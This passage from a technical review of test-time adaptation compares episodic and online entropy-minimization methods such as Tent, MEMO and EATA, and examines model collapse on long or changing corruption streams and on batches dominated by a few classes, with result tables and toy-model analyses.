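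In these results, episodic Tent has higher error than adapting the statistics alone (BN adaptation), which averages 66.5% at severity 5. However, BN adaptation used batches of 256 and gave the stored training statistics half the weight, while Tent used only the statistics of its own 64 images. *RDumb* (Press et al.) reports a fairer baseline, a ResNet-50 with 68.5% error on the same corruptions using batches of 64 and no stored statistics.

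Compared with that figure, the episodic step gave no improvement and may have made the result 0.9 points worse, although a difference that small between two papers could come from their implementations. Online Tent improved on the same figure by 11.1 points, close to the 10.4 that Zhao and colleagues measured after tuning with labels. The online gain on ImageNet-C therefore does not seem to depend on that tuning. The 2.0-point episodic gain in TTAB probably depends on it at least in part, because that protocol uses the labels to choose among up to 26 sets of parameters for each batch.

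### How quickly the gain arrives

An online model answers its first batches with parameters that have barely changed, so a short stream gains little. Niu and colleagues measured this on Gaussian noise at severity 5 by giving Tent fewer test images. Its accuracy was 15.2% on 2,048 images, 17.5% on 4,096, 20.9% on 10,000 and 28.4% on the full 50,000. Episodic Tent scored 14.6% on the full set, so online updating was barely ahead after 2,048 images, or 32 batches. Accuracy on shorter streams was erratic, at 18.2% on 512 images and 14.8% on 1,024, so it is unclear exactly when online updating pulls ahead.

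Each score is an average that includes the slow start, so it understates the model's accuracy by the end. If accuracy on the first 10,000 images of the full stream was the same as in the shorter run, accuracy on the other 40,000 was about 30%.

Better filtering makes accuracy rise faster. ETA, which is EATA without its penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, learns only from images whose predictions have low entropy and differ from the running average. Press and colleagues ran it on four corruption types that the main benchmark leaves out, at every severity. Each time, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or roughly 200 steps, and then declined, more slowly than it had risen, even though the stream had not changed. A standard ImageNet-C condition lasts 782 steps, so about three-quarters of it comes after the peak.

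Wang and colleagues' online and offline results also show that a slow start reduces the gain by a larger share on a short stream. Online updating captured 78% of the entropy step's offline gain on ImageNet-C, but 56% on the handwritten digits, where a single pass has only 79 batches.

The digits also show that the early peak is not universal. With 100 offline passes, nearly 8,000 steps, Tent's error fell from 8.2% after ten passes to 6.5%. Results differed on two other digit sets. On USPS, which contains scanned handwritten digits, error fell from 18.0% with new statistics alone to 16.3% after one pass and 14.4% after ten. On MNIST-M, handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, one pass lowered error from 39.7% to 37.0%, and nine more lowered it by only another 0.2 points.

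In the reverse direction, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the model's error from 71.3% without adaptation to 79.8%. The shift was fixed and there were plenty of images, but most of the predictions the model learned from were wrong.

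## Adapting to a single batch or a single input

Episodic updating keeps nothing from earlier batches, so each update can use only the current inputs. A single prediction on a single image gives very little signal, because an update can always lower the entropy by raising the probability of the class the model already predicts. A more useful signal needs many predictions that depend on the same parameters. These can come from a batch of images, the pixels of one image, or augmented copies of one image.

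### Tent on one image at a time

In *MEMO*, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) measured how much a single prediction contributes by running Tent with a batch size of 1 and restoring the model after every image. They mixed each image's statistics with the stored ones, as Schneider and colleagues do, giving the image a weight of 1/17. The table gives the mCE on ImageNet-C.

| Network | Unadapted | Single-image statistics | Same, plus episodic Tent | MEMO |
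|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| ResNet-50 trained with MoEx and CutMix | 74.8 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Robust vision transformer (RVT*-small) | 49.4 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 40.6 |

On the standard ResNet-50, the new statistics lowered the mCE by 5.3 points and the entropy step lowered it by another 1.0. Across the four networks, the entropy step lowered the mCE by between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and its effect on ImageNet-R was about as small. Any gain means that the step changed the predicted class of some images. The step acts on shared parameters and not directly on the class scores, so it can reverse the order of two nearly tied classes, which probably explains the small improvement.

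### How MEMO gets more from the same image

MEMO stands for "marginal entropy minimization with one test point". For each image, it does the following:

1. It makes B randomly altered copies of the image. Zhang and colleagues used 64 copies for a ResNet-50 and created them with AugMix, which blends several simple edits and leaves out any that resemble the benchmark's corruptions.
2. It runs the copies through the network and averages their predicted probabilities to get p̄, the *marginal* prediction.
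3. It computes the entropy of p̄ and takes one gradient step on all the network's parameters, not only γ and β.
4. It predicts the class of the original, unaltered image with the updated network.
5. It restores the trained parameters before the next image.

Suppose a network gives an image a 55% probability of showing a cat and 45% of showing a dog. Minimizing the entropy of that prediction favours cat. If three altered copies of the image receive cat probabilities of 40%, 20% and 30%, the average is 30%, so minimizing the entropy of the averaged prediction favours dog. Averaging over copies can therefore either correct a mistake or introduce one.

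MEMO averages the predictions before computing the entropy because copies can be confident and still disagree. If one copy gets (0.9, 0.1) and another gets (0.1, 0.9), each has an entropy of only 0.325, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two classes, 0.693. In general,

H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) + (1/B) Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far each copy's prediction lies from the average. The first term falls as the copies become more confident, and the second falls as they come to agree. In the example, the terms are 0.325 and 0.368.

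Zhang and colleagues tested how much the agreement term helps by minimizing only the first term, which amounts to running episodic Tent on a batch of altered copies. On the robust vision transformer, this gave an mCE of 41.2, compared with 40.6 for MEMO and 47.9 for episodic Tent on the unaltered image. Most of MEMO's advantage there seems to come from using the copies rather than from making them agree. Some of the advantage may also come from updating every parameter, since Tent normally updates only the normalization layers.

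A gradient step on the copies can help even when averaging their predictions hurts, because the final prediction uses the original image. Averaging with no adaptation raised the transformer's mCE from 49.4 to 53.0, but a gradient step computed from that same average lowered it to 40.6. On CIFAR-10-C, though, averaging alone gave nearly all the gain, lowering a ResNet-26's error from 22.5% to 19.9%, compared with 19.6% for MEMO. MEMO also increased the error on some corruptions, such as the most severe defocus blur, where it rose from 24.1% to 26.4%.

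Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of steps on four extra corruption types that the benchmark sets aside for tuning, then used the same values on the test sets, so these scores do not depend on oracle model selection.

### One image against a batch of 64

Zhang and colleagues also ran Tent on the standard ResNet-50 with batches of 64, both online and episodically.

| Method | Images per prediction or update | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-R, error (%) | ImageNet-A, error (%) |
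|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 1 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 |
| Statistics only | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 99.8 |
| Tent, episodic | 64 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 |
| Tent, online | 64 | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 |

On ImageNet-C, a batch helps far more than copies of one image because all the images in the batch share a corruption. Episodic Tent beat MEMO by 5.2 points, and keeping the updated parameters between batches gained another 10.3. Episodic Tent did worse than updating the statistics alone, but the statistics-only run had larger batches and also used the stored statistics, as in Niu and colleagues' comparison. Tent's two ImageNet-R errors match to the decimal those that Niu and colleagues later published, so the two papers may not provide independent evidence.

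MEMO did better than episodic Tent on ImageNet-R. The images in ImageNet-R come in many styles, so a batch has no single shift for the update to correct. ImageNet-A contains hard-to-classify photographs with no common corruption, and no method helped the ResNet-50 much there. On the vision transformer, MEMO lowered the ImageNet-A error from 73.9% to 69.8%, while using statistics from 256 images raised it to 78.3% and online Tent raised it to 82.1%.

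A system that receives images one at a time can adapt on batches if it stores recent images. In *Domain-Specific Block Selection and Paired-View Pseudo-Labeling for Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), each method stores the last b images and updates once every b images, with a smaller learning rate for smaller b. On a stream of gradually changing CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the unadapted model's error was 43.5%, while Tent's was 23.6% with a buffer of 8 images and 18.6% with a buffer of 32. This is online updating because the parameters carry over between updates. It also requires the system to store users' images temporarily.

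### What happens to MEMO without resets

In Zhang and colleagues' preliminary experiments without resets, MEMO tended to collapse to predicting one label for every input, as Seto and colleagues also saw. Zhao and colleagues measured the same failure in TTAB. On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO had 38.1% error in episodic mode and 85.2% online, compared with 44.3% for the unadapted model. Always predicting the same class would give 90% error, because the dataset has ten equally common classes. Tent, by contrast, did better online than in episodic mode on the same benchmark.

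One likely cause is that MEMO changes all the weights, so a run of bad updates can damage much more of the network. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating only the batch normalization layers, or penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. Their results with online Tent on the vision transformer support this explanation. Updating every parameter instead of only the normalization layers improved the ImageNet-C mCE from 46.8 to 44.7, but raised the ImageNet-R error from 50.7% to 74.1%, compared with 52.3% for the unadapted model. With resets, a bad update affects only the image or batch that produced it.

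### Why the order of the images changed MEMO's score

If a method adapts to each image separately and always starts from the trained parameters, the order of the images cannot affect its average error. But Zhao and colleagues report 12.7% error for episodic MEMO on a CIFAR-10-C stream in which neighbouring images tend to share a class, which is a third of its error on the shuffled stream. They report 0.1% under a strong label shift, where a few classes dominate. These results imply that some information passes between the images.

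Zhao and colleagues explain in their appendix that TTAB's version of MEMO computes a gradient for each image from that image's own copies, sums the gradients across the batch, and makes one update that all the images share. The example configuration in their released code uses batches of 64 and has a separate switch for episodic mode, which resets the model after each batch rather than after each image.

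When all images in a batch share one update, its effect depends on the mix of classes in the batch. Suppose that 60 of the 64 images in a batch show trucks. Most of the gradients favour "truck", and a model that predicts "truck" for every image has 6% error. On a batch with equal numbers of all ten classes, the same model has 90% error. The collapse that makes MEMO fail online can therefore help on a batch dominated by one class, and the reset undoes it before the next batch, which another class may dominate.

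TTAB uses the test labels to choose the stopping point for each batch, which probably makes this effect larger. The protocol can keep the steps that move the model towards the dominant class when they help, and discard steps that move it towards the wrong class. The shared update and the labels together are the most likely explanation for the 12.7%, although no published experiment separates them. Zhao and colleagues instead credit MEMO's adaptation to individual instances, but that does not explain why the error is three times as high when the images are shuffled. Rerunning MEMO with a batch size of 1, or with a fixed number of steps, would test both explanations.

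A real system might also receive runs of images from one class, so a method could legitimately exploit them, but it is hard to know when to do so without labels. If a model predicts "truck" 60 times, the batch may contain 60 trucks, or the model may be misclassifying a varied batch. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) shows more generally that if two deployments produce the same unlabelled evidence but have different best actions, no rule that uses only that evidence can reliably choose between them. TTAB uses labels to determine which case applies to each batch, so the 12.7% does not tell an operator without them what to expect.

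### Many predictions from one image

In semantic segmentation, adapting to a single image can work about as well as adapting to the whole test set. Wang and colleagues reached 36.4% intersection-over-union with ten steps on each image, compared with 35.8% when adapting offline to the whole set. This score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. In image classification, however, episodic Tent falls well behind online Tent.

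Segmentation differs because the loss is the mean entropy over all N pixels of the image,

L = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_c s_ic log s_ic

where s_ic is the probability that pixel i belongs to class c. An image of 1,000 by 500 pixels yields half a million predictions that all depend on the same γ and β. They are worth far fewer independent examples, because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object and share the same mistakes. On the other hand, every pixel comes from the same camera, weather and lighting, so the update learns from exactly the conditions in which the network has to predict.

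Normalization statistics estimated from a single image are noisy. According to *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation* (2023), entropy minimization on one image can improve segmentation, especially when the system keeps the stored statistics and updates only the learnable parameters. Tent, by default, replaces the stored statistics with ones computed from the test data. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) makes several versions of the model, each with a different mix of stored and test-image statistics, and combines their segmentations using entropy-based weights, without taking a gradient step.

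### Speech models and vision-language models

A spoken-language model also makes many predictions per input, because it chooses each token of its answer from a probability distribution. Wu and colleagues summed the entropy of these distributions over each answer's tokens and updated 2.58 million parameters, about 0.05% of the model. The table gives the results of their episodic updates on recordings with background noise.

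| Task and measure | Unadapted | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate (%), lower is better | 5.83 | 5.47 | 5.23 | 5.49 |
| Same, learning only from tokens with at least 80% confidence | 5.83 | 5.54 | 5.23 | 4.99 |
| Translation into English, BLEU, higher is better | 25.33 | 25.96 | 26.69 | 26.98 |
| Translation from English, BLEU, higher is better | 31.41 | 32.20 | 32.80 | 33.38 |
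| Questions about audio, accuracy (%) | 36.11 | 36.31 | 36.62 | 36.80 |

With the confidence filter, transcription kept improving between three and five steps, whereas without it transcription got worse again. This is presumably because the filter kept the extra steps from reinforcing tokens the model was unsure of. The filter did not help translation or question answering, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it removed too many of the updates for those tasks.

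The gains were larger on recordings with both noise and echo, where the word error rate started at 32.73% and fell by up to 6.41 points. The results for the best settings are somewhat optimistic because Wu and colleagues chose those settings using the test data. They report no online version, so it is unclear whether keeping the updated parameters from one input to the next would have worked better.

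In a vision-language model, test-time adaptation can adjust the text prompt instead of the network's weights. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) divides test-time methods for these models into episodic and online ones. CLIP, the most widely used vision-language model, turns the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors. It gives higher probability to classes whose vectors are closer to the image's. *Prompt tuning* replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that gradient descent can adjust. Adjusting the prompt vectors moves the vector of every class, which changes the class probabilities.

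An episodic version adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of each batch and discards the change after predicting. *VPA* (2023) applies this idea to the image side with a *visual prompt*, a small set of adjustable values that the network receives along with the image. For a batch of images, it minimizes the ordinary prediction entropy. For a single image, it makes altered copies of it and minimizes the entropy of their average prediction, as MEMO does.

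## What carried-over parameters cost when the stream changes

While the shift stays the same, most models do better if they keep the corrections they learned from earlier batches. When the stream changes, the kept parameters can lower accuracy, either because they still fit the previous conditions or because a long run of updates has damaged them for all conditions. Benchmarks with changing streams often also have batches dominated by a few classes, which distort the normalization statistics. Restoring γ and β doesn't correct this distortion.

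### Parameters fitted to an earlier shift

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced CoTTA, a method for changing streams, and compared it with two versions of Tent. One version reset to the trained parameters whenever the corruption changed, and the other never did. The experiment ran a 28-layer wide residual network on the fifteen CIFAR-10-C corruptions in sequence, at severity 5, with 10,000 images of each. The table gives error in per cent, in the order of the stream.

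| Corruption | Statistics only | Tent, reset at each change | Tent, never reset | Cost of not resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 28.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 0.0 |
| Shot noise | 26.1 | 23.5 | 20.6 | −2.9 |
| Impulse noise | 36.3 | 33.0 | 28.6 | −4.4 |
| Defocus blur | 12.8 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| Glass blur | 35.3 | 31.8 | 31.1 | −0.7 |
| Motion blur | 14.2 | 13.7 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Zoom blur | 12.1 | 10.8 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
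| Snow | 17.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 3.2 |
| Frost | 17.4 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 2.4 |
| Fog | 15.3 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 4.9 |
| Brightness | 8.4 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Contrast | 12.6 | 12.1 | 20.3 | 8.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 23.8 | 22.0 | 25.7 | 3.7 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 17.3 | 20.8 | 3.5 |
| JPEG compression | 27.3 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 0.7 |
| **Mean** | 20.4 | 18.6 | 20.7 | 2.1 |

Carrying the parameters over helped at first. The stream opens with three kinds of noise, and the parameters Tent learned on Gaussian noise also suited shot and impulse noise, where Tent without resets beat Tent with resets. This advantage ended at defocus blur, the first corruption that wasn't noise. From motion blur onwards, Tent without resets was worse on every corruption. Its mean error over the whole stream was 20.7%, compared with 20.4% for new statistics alone, so adding the entropy step did not improve on them.

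The benchmark signalled each change, so the 2.1 points are the benefit of resetting at exactly the right times on this stream. The unadapted model had 43.5% error, far more than either adapted version.

The gap reaches 8.2 points on contrast but falls to 0.7 on JPEG compression, the last corruption in the stream. This suggests that on CIFAR-10-C the gap comes mostly from a poor fit between old parameters and new images, since lasting damage would also have shown up at the end.

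The result was very different on CIFAR-100-C, with the same learning rate but a different network. Tent without resets began with 37.2% error, against 42.1% for new statistics alone. But it was 10 points worse by the fourth corruption, 29 points worse by the ninth and 49 points worse on the last, where its error was 90.4%. Its average error was 60.9%, against 35.4% for new statistics and 46.4% for the unadapted model. The consistent rise in error across different corruptions suggests that the damage builds up.

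### Returning to conditions seen before

A stream that returns to an earlier condition can separate the two kinds of accuracy loss. If the parameters fit the wrong condition, accuracy should recover once the earlier condition returns and the model adapts again. If the updates have done lasting damage, accuracy should be lower at each return.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* includes a test of adaptation to a changing stream in semantic segmentation. A transformer trained to label ordinary street scenes received 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, one at a time, and the sequence repeated ten times. The table gives intersection-over-union in per cent, where higher is better.

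| | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 |
| Tent, round 1 | 69.0 | 40.2 | 60.1 | 57.3 |
| Tent, round 4 | 66.5 | 36.3 | 58.7 | 54.0 |
| Tent, round 7 | 64.2 | 32.8 | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| Tent, round 10 | 61.8 | 29.8 | 51.9 | 47.8 |

Tent's accuracy fell on every condition at every return shown, and by round 10 it was 7 to 11 points below its round 1 scores. Tent had gained almost nothing in round 1, so it had little to offset these losses.

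Guha Majumdar and Saha found no such decline on CIFAR-10-C in August 2026. They ran 256 batches without a reset, in blocks of 32 batches drawn from six corruptions at severity 5. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared in two blocks, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.37% to 76.37% between the two Gaussian noise blocks, and from 86.52% to 86.67% between the two motion blur blocks.

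The rise on Gaussian noise may overstate what Tent retained. New statistics alone scored exactly 72.46% on both rounds of Gaussian noise and exactly 85.94% on both rounds of motion blur, so the same images were probably used both times. If so, some of Tent's gain could come from having already adapted to them. The comparison is also with Tent's first round, not with a version that reset, so it doesn't measure the cost of carrying parameters from one corruption to the next. It does show that 256 updates were too few to cause visible collapse on this benchmark.

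EATA was equally stable in that test, apparently because the filter that decides which images to learn from rejected nearly all of them. On both visits to Gaussian noise, its accuracy matched that of new statistics alone to two decimal places.

### Batch size and the number of updates

Larger batches give fewer updates for a fixed number of images. Guha Majumdar and Saha varied the batch size on the same six corruptions, this time resetting for each condition and averaging the results over severities 3 and 5. Each condition has 10,000 images.

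| Batch size | Updates per condition | Statistics only, accuracy (%) | Tent, accuracy (%) | Added by the entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 313 | 82.27 | 83.82 | 1.55 |
| 128 | 79 | 83.35 | 85.06 | 1.71 |
| 512 | 20 | 83.62 | 84.77 | 1.15 |

New statistics worked better with every increase in batch size, because larger samples give better estimates. Tent peaked at a batch size of 128 in 7 of the 12 combinations of corruption and severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that larger batches left it too few updates, though they did not vary batch size and the number of updates separately. Having too few updates would also matter after conditions change, when an online model needs them to replace its old correction.

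At the other extreme, a batch size of one gives the most updates and the noisiest. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, study models that adapt to one image at a time and store no past images. They argue that without a batch to average over, the model overfits slightly to each image, and over thousands of steps these small errors leave it overconfident in a few classes. Their ImageNet-C stream has 5,000 images for each of 15 corruptions, so a full pass allows up to 75,000 updates.

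### A benchmark long enough to show slow damage

Many streams in published tests are too short to show whether a method eventually fails, so Press and colleagues built the Continuously Changing Corruptions benchmark (CCC). Until then, the usual long test on ImageNet was *concatenated ImageNet-C*, which joins the fifteen corruptions at severity 5 into a stream of 750,000 images. That stream is still short, and it switches abruptly between corruptions, some much harder than others, so accuracy changes sharply even if the method is stable.

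Each CCC image has two corruptions. As the stream proceeds, one becomes less severe and the other more severe, in steps of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5. When the first corruption has faded out, a third starts to replace the second. A run contains 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64.

Press and colleagues also hold the difficulty roughly constant. They measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on every pair of corruptions at every combination of severities. They then chose the path between two corruptions along which that accuracy stays closest to a target of 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard). Each step lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. At the middle speed, an average transition in CCC-Medium takes 34 steps, or about 68,000 images. With three random orders for each difficulty and speed, the benchmark has 27 runs.

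The table gives average accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50. None of these methods resets the whole model.

| Method | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

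Tent collapsed on all four streams. On CCC-Easy it classified 3.9% of images correctly, compared with 34.1% for the same network without adaptation. Recomputing the normalization statistics for each batch improved accuracy on all four streams, and the gain did not decay over time because nothing carries over between batches. Tent's drop in accuracy must therefore come from the γ and β it carried from one batch to the next.

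Results on a shorter test can mislead. ETA had the highest accuracy in the table on concatenated ImageNet-C and showed no sign of decline, but its accuracy fell to 1.1% on CCC-Medium. SLR, which adds a loss term that encourages varied predictions, averaged 22.2% on CCC-Easy with a spread of 18.4 points across nine runs, so it apparently worked on some runs and failed on others.

Apart from updating the normalization statistics alone, only EATA beat the unadapted ResNet-50 on all four streams. EATA has a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which ETA lacks, but adaptation still lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on CCC-Medium, from 42.0% to 38.5%. Raising the penalty's weight from 2,000 to 3,000 lowered accuracy to 27.8%, and raising it to 4,000 lowered it to 16.5%. Press and colleagues do not explain why a stronger penalty made the model worse.

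Tent's error on concatenated ImageNet-C was 84.4% in the CCC paper, which seems to conflict with the CoTTA paper. There, Tent without resets averaged 66.5% error over ten orders of the same corruptions, better than new statistics at 72.1%. The most likely reason for the difference is the length of the stream. Doloriel and colleagues, who cite the CoTTA paper as one source for their set-up, use 5,000 images per corruption instead of 50,000. If the CoTTA tests did the same, Tent had seen only a tenth as many images, and most of the degradation had not yet happened.

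### How entropy descent can pass through the accurate region and leave it

Press and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in accuracy with a classifier small enough to analyse. Its data come from two Gaussians, one for each class, centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They rotated the data by 45 degrees so that both coordinates help distinguish the classes, which limits what batch normalization can do by rescaling each coordinate separately.

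The model is a batch normalization layer followed by a linear layer with a sigmoid output. It is trained on clean points and then applied to corrupted ones, which are rotated by a further 20 degrees and have extra noise, mostly perpendicular to the line joining the classes. Tent then adjusts the two scales γ₁ and γ₂ for 60,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, using all 300,000 points in every step.

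Press and colleagues ran two versions that differ only in the strength of the noise, whose variance along its main direction is 4 in one and 25 in the other. With the weaker noise, Tent found a direction that separates the classes well and stayed there. With the stronger noise, it also found the accurate direction but then moved past it and ended in a region of low entropy and low accuracy.

The gradient explains why. The model's score for a point is

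s = w₁γ₁x̄₁ + w₂γ₂x̄₂

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the standardized coordinates and w₁ and w₂ are the fixed weights of the linear layer. The derivative of the entropy with respect to s is −s p(1 − p). While the scores are small, p(1 − p) is close to ¼, so the average gradient for each scale is approximately

∂H/∂γⱼ ≈ −¼ · mean(s · wⱼx̄ⱼ)

Each scale therefore grows faster the more closely its coordinate follows the current score, regardless of the labels. Suppose that w₁ = w₂ = w, so that the sum of the two coordinates separates the classes, and let r be the correlation between the coordinates. With learning rate η, each step multiplies γ₁ + γ₂ by 1 + ηw²(1 + r)/4 and γ₁ − γ₂ by 1 + ηw²(1 − r)/4.

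On clean data the class signal moves both coordinates together, so r is positive, γ₁ + γ₂ grows faster than γ₁ − γ₂, and the classifier keeps pointing along the class direction. Strong noise that pushes the coordinates in opposite directions makes r negative. At r = −0.5, the growth rate of γ₁ − γ₂ is three times that of γ₁ + γ₂, and the classifier turns towards the noise. Points spread furthest in the noise direction, so they lie far from the decision boundary and receive confident predictions, even though their position is only weakly related to their class.

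If γ₁ and γ₂ were equal, their difference would stay at zero and the turn would never begin. Press and colleagues make them unequal by rotating the noise by a different angle from the signal. As the classifier turns, it can pass through the direction that best separates the rotated classes, which is why accuracy rises before it falls. The approximation fails once the scores grow large, so it describes the start of the turn better than the end.

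The collapse in this example comes from the objective itself. Outdated parameters and noisy batches can't explain it, because the data don't change over time and every step uses all of them. On a real stream, the objective may therefore need only enough steps to cause slow damage, and a changing stream brings both more steps and new kinds of noise. CCC has no matching run with one fixed corruption, so we don't know how much of Tent's losses comes from the changes themselves.

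### Tent's long run on CIFAR-10-C

Collapse is not inevitable, even on a very long stream. Press and colleagues ran Tent on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5, repeated indefinitely, and it had not collapsed after 100 million images, more than thirteen times the length of a CCC run. They take this as a reason to test on ImageNet, since a method can look safe on CIFAR-10-C and still fail at a larger scale.

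The two-cloud model offers one explanation, because in its stable case the noise is too weak to turn the classifier. The number of classes may also matter. Tent did not deteriorate on ten classes but did on a hundred and on a thousand, though the networks in these tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even on CIFAR-10-C, the result depends on the stream. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* also describes a gradual version in which each corruption climbs from severity 1 to 5 and back before the next one starts. Tent without resets had 30.7% error there, against 24.8% for the unadapted model and 13.7% for new statistics. This is a collapse by this report's definition, even though no change was abrupt. It is compatible with the finding of Press and colleagues, who write only that Tent did not fall to *chance level* on their longer version of the gradual stream. The gradual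 stream also contains many mild images, which the unadapted model already handles well, so Tent can do less harm before its error exceeds the unadapted model's.

### Twenty visits to the same conditions

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, repeated a sequence of corruptions 20 times to mimic the conditions of systems such as a surveillance camera, which meets the same lighting every day. The methods they compared include EATA, a close relative of Tent, but not Tent itself. RoTTA and TRIBE are two other methods for changing streams, and PeTTA is their own. The table gives the percentage error on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted model's error is 82.0%.

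| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 60.4 | 59.3 | 79.1 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 68.3 | 62.1 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 63.6 | 64.0 | 69.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| PeTTA | 65.3 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

EATA looked like the best of the four methods after one visit, but it became worse than the unadapted model on its sixth visit, and TRIBE did on its eleventh. A method called ROID did not collapse, and its error stayed between 62% and 63% for all 20 visits, although on CIFAR-10-C it was about 73% from the start.

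In collapsed models, the pairs of classes most likely to merge were those whose features the original model already placed close together. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA ended up labelling almost every animal "deer" and almost every vehicle "airplane".

Hoang and colleagues explain the process with a simulated classifier that keeps an estimated mean and variance for each of two classes. The true classes have means 0 and 2 and variance 1. For each batch, the classifier labels the points with its current estimates, then moves each estimated mean 5% of the way towards the average of the points it just assigned to that class. The classifier worked well without interference. When they flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels to class 0 at every step, the estimate for class 0 spread until it covered both classes, with mean 1 and variance 2, and the classifier assigned every point to it.

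They also derive when the drift continues. Let ε be the share of points labelled 0 that really belong to class 1, and let d be the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1. The estimate keeps moving towards class 1 as long as

ε > 1 − d/2

where 2 is the distance between the true means. At the start, d = 2, so any steady error starts the drift. Once the estimate has moved from 0 to 0.4, d is 1.6, and the drift stops unless more than 20% of the class-0 labels are wrong. A constant error of 10% would therefore shift the estimate to 0.2 and no further. Collapse requires an error rate that keeps growing, which can happen because an estimate closer to class 1 captures more of its points.

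PeTTA tries to interrupt this growth. It measures how far each class's average features have moved from their original values. As the distance increases, it makes smaller updates and pulls the parameters harder towards their trained values. On a CCC stream of 80,000 batches, it had 64% error, compared with 83% for the unadapted model and 95% for RoTTA. PeTTA needs feature statistics from the training distribution, which a user may not have.

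These results reflect both the recurring corruptions and the class imbalance within each batch, where most images come from a few classes. The class imbalance probably explains why EATA had 81.6% error on its first visit to CIFAR-10-C, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted model.

### Batches dominated by a few classes

Images that arrive together often show the same things. A camera on a motorway may record trucks for several minutes, so the mix of classes changes along the stream even if the weather doesn't. This breaks the assumption behind test-batch statistics that a batch's statistics differ from the stored ones because of the shift and not because of the objects in the images.

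Suppose a channel's activation averages 4 on trucks and 1 on each of the other nine classes, with a variance of 1 within each class. In a balanced batch, its mean is 1.3 and its standard deviation is 1.35, so a typical truck standardizes to 2.0 and a typical image of anything else to −0.2. In a batch made up entirely of trucks, the mean is 4 and a typical truck standardizes to 0. That is much closer to the value for the other classes in the balanced batch than to the value for trucks, so standardizing has removed this channel's evidence that the image shows a truck.

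Zhao and colleagues measured the effect in TTAB. In the first two rows of the table, neighbouring images in a corrupted stream tend to share a class. The next three rows use ordinary CIFAR-10 images with an uneven mix of classes, and smaller values of the parameter α make the mix more uneven. The numbers are error in per cent, and those for Tent use oracle model selection.

| Test stream | Unadapted | Statistics only | Tent, episodic | Tent, online |
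|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, correlated classes | 44.3 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| ImageNet-C, correlated classes | 82.4 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.01 | 7.8 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 5.5 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 1 | 6.5 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 16.2 |

On the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, new statistics alone raised the error by 35.6 points. Tent had almost the same error whether it reset after every batch or never did, because resetting restores γ and β, but the next batch still supplies its own distorted μ and σ. Batch statistics also raised the error on the uncorrupted images from 7.8% to 77.8%, even though there was no image shift to correct. Shortening the reset interval would therefore not address the cause of Tent's failure on such a stream.

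Carried-over parameters can still do harm of their own on these streams. SHOT, whose loss rewards varied predictions, had 41.3% error on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream in episodic mode and 51.2% online. At α = 0.01, the gap was larger, with 10.1% error in episodic mode and 39.1% online. Pushing for varied predictions is wrong when a batch contains only one class, and online updating accumulates the effect over successive batches.

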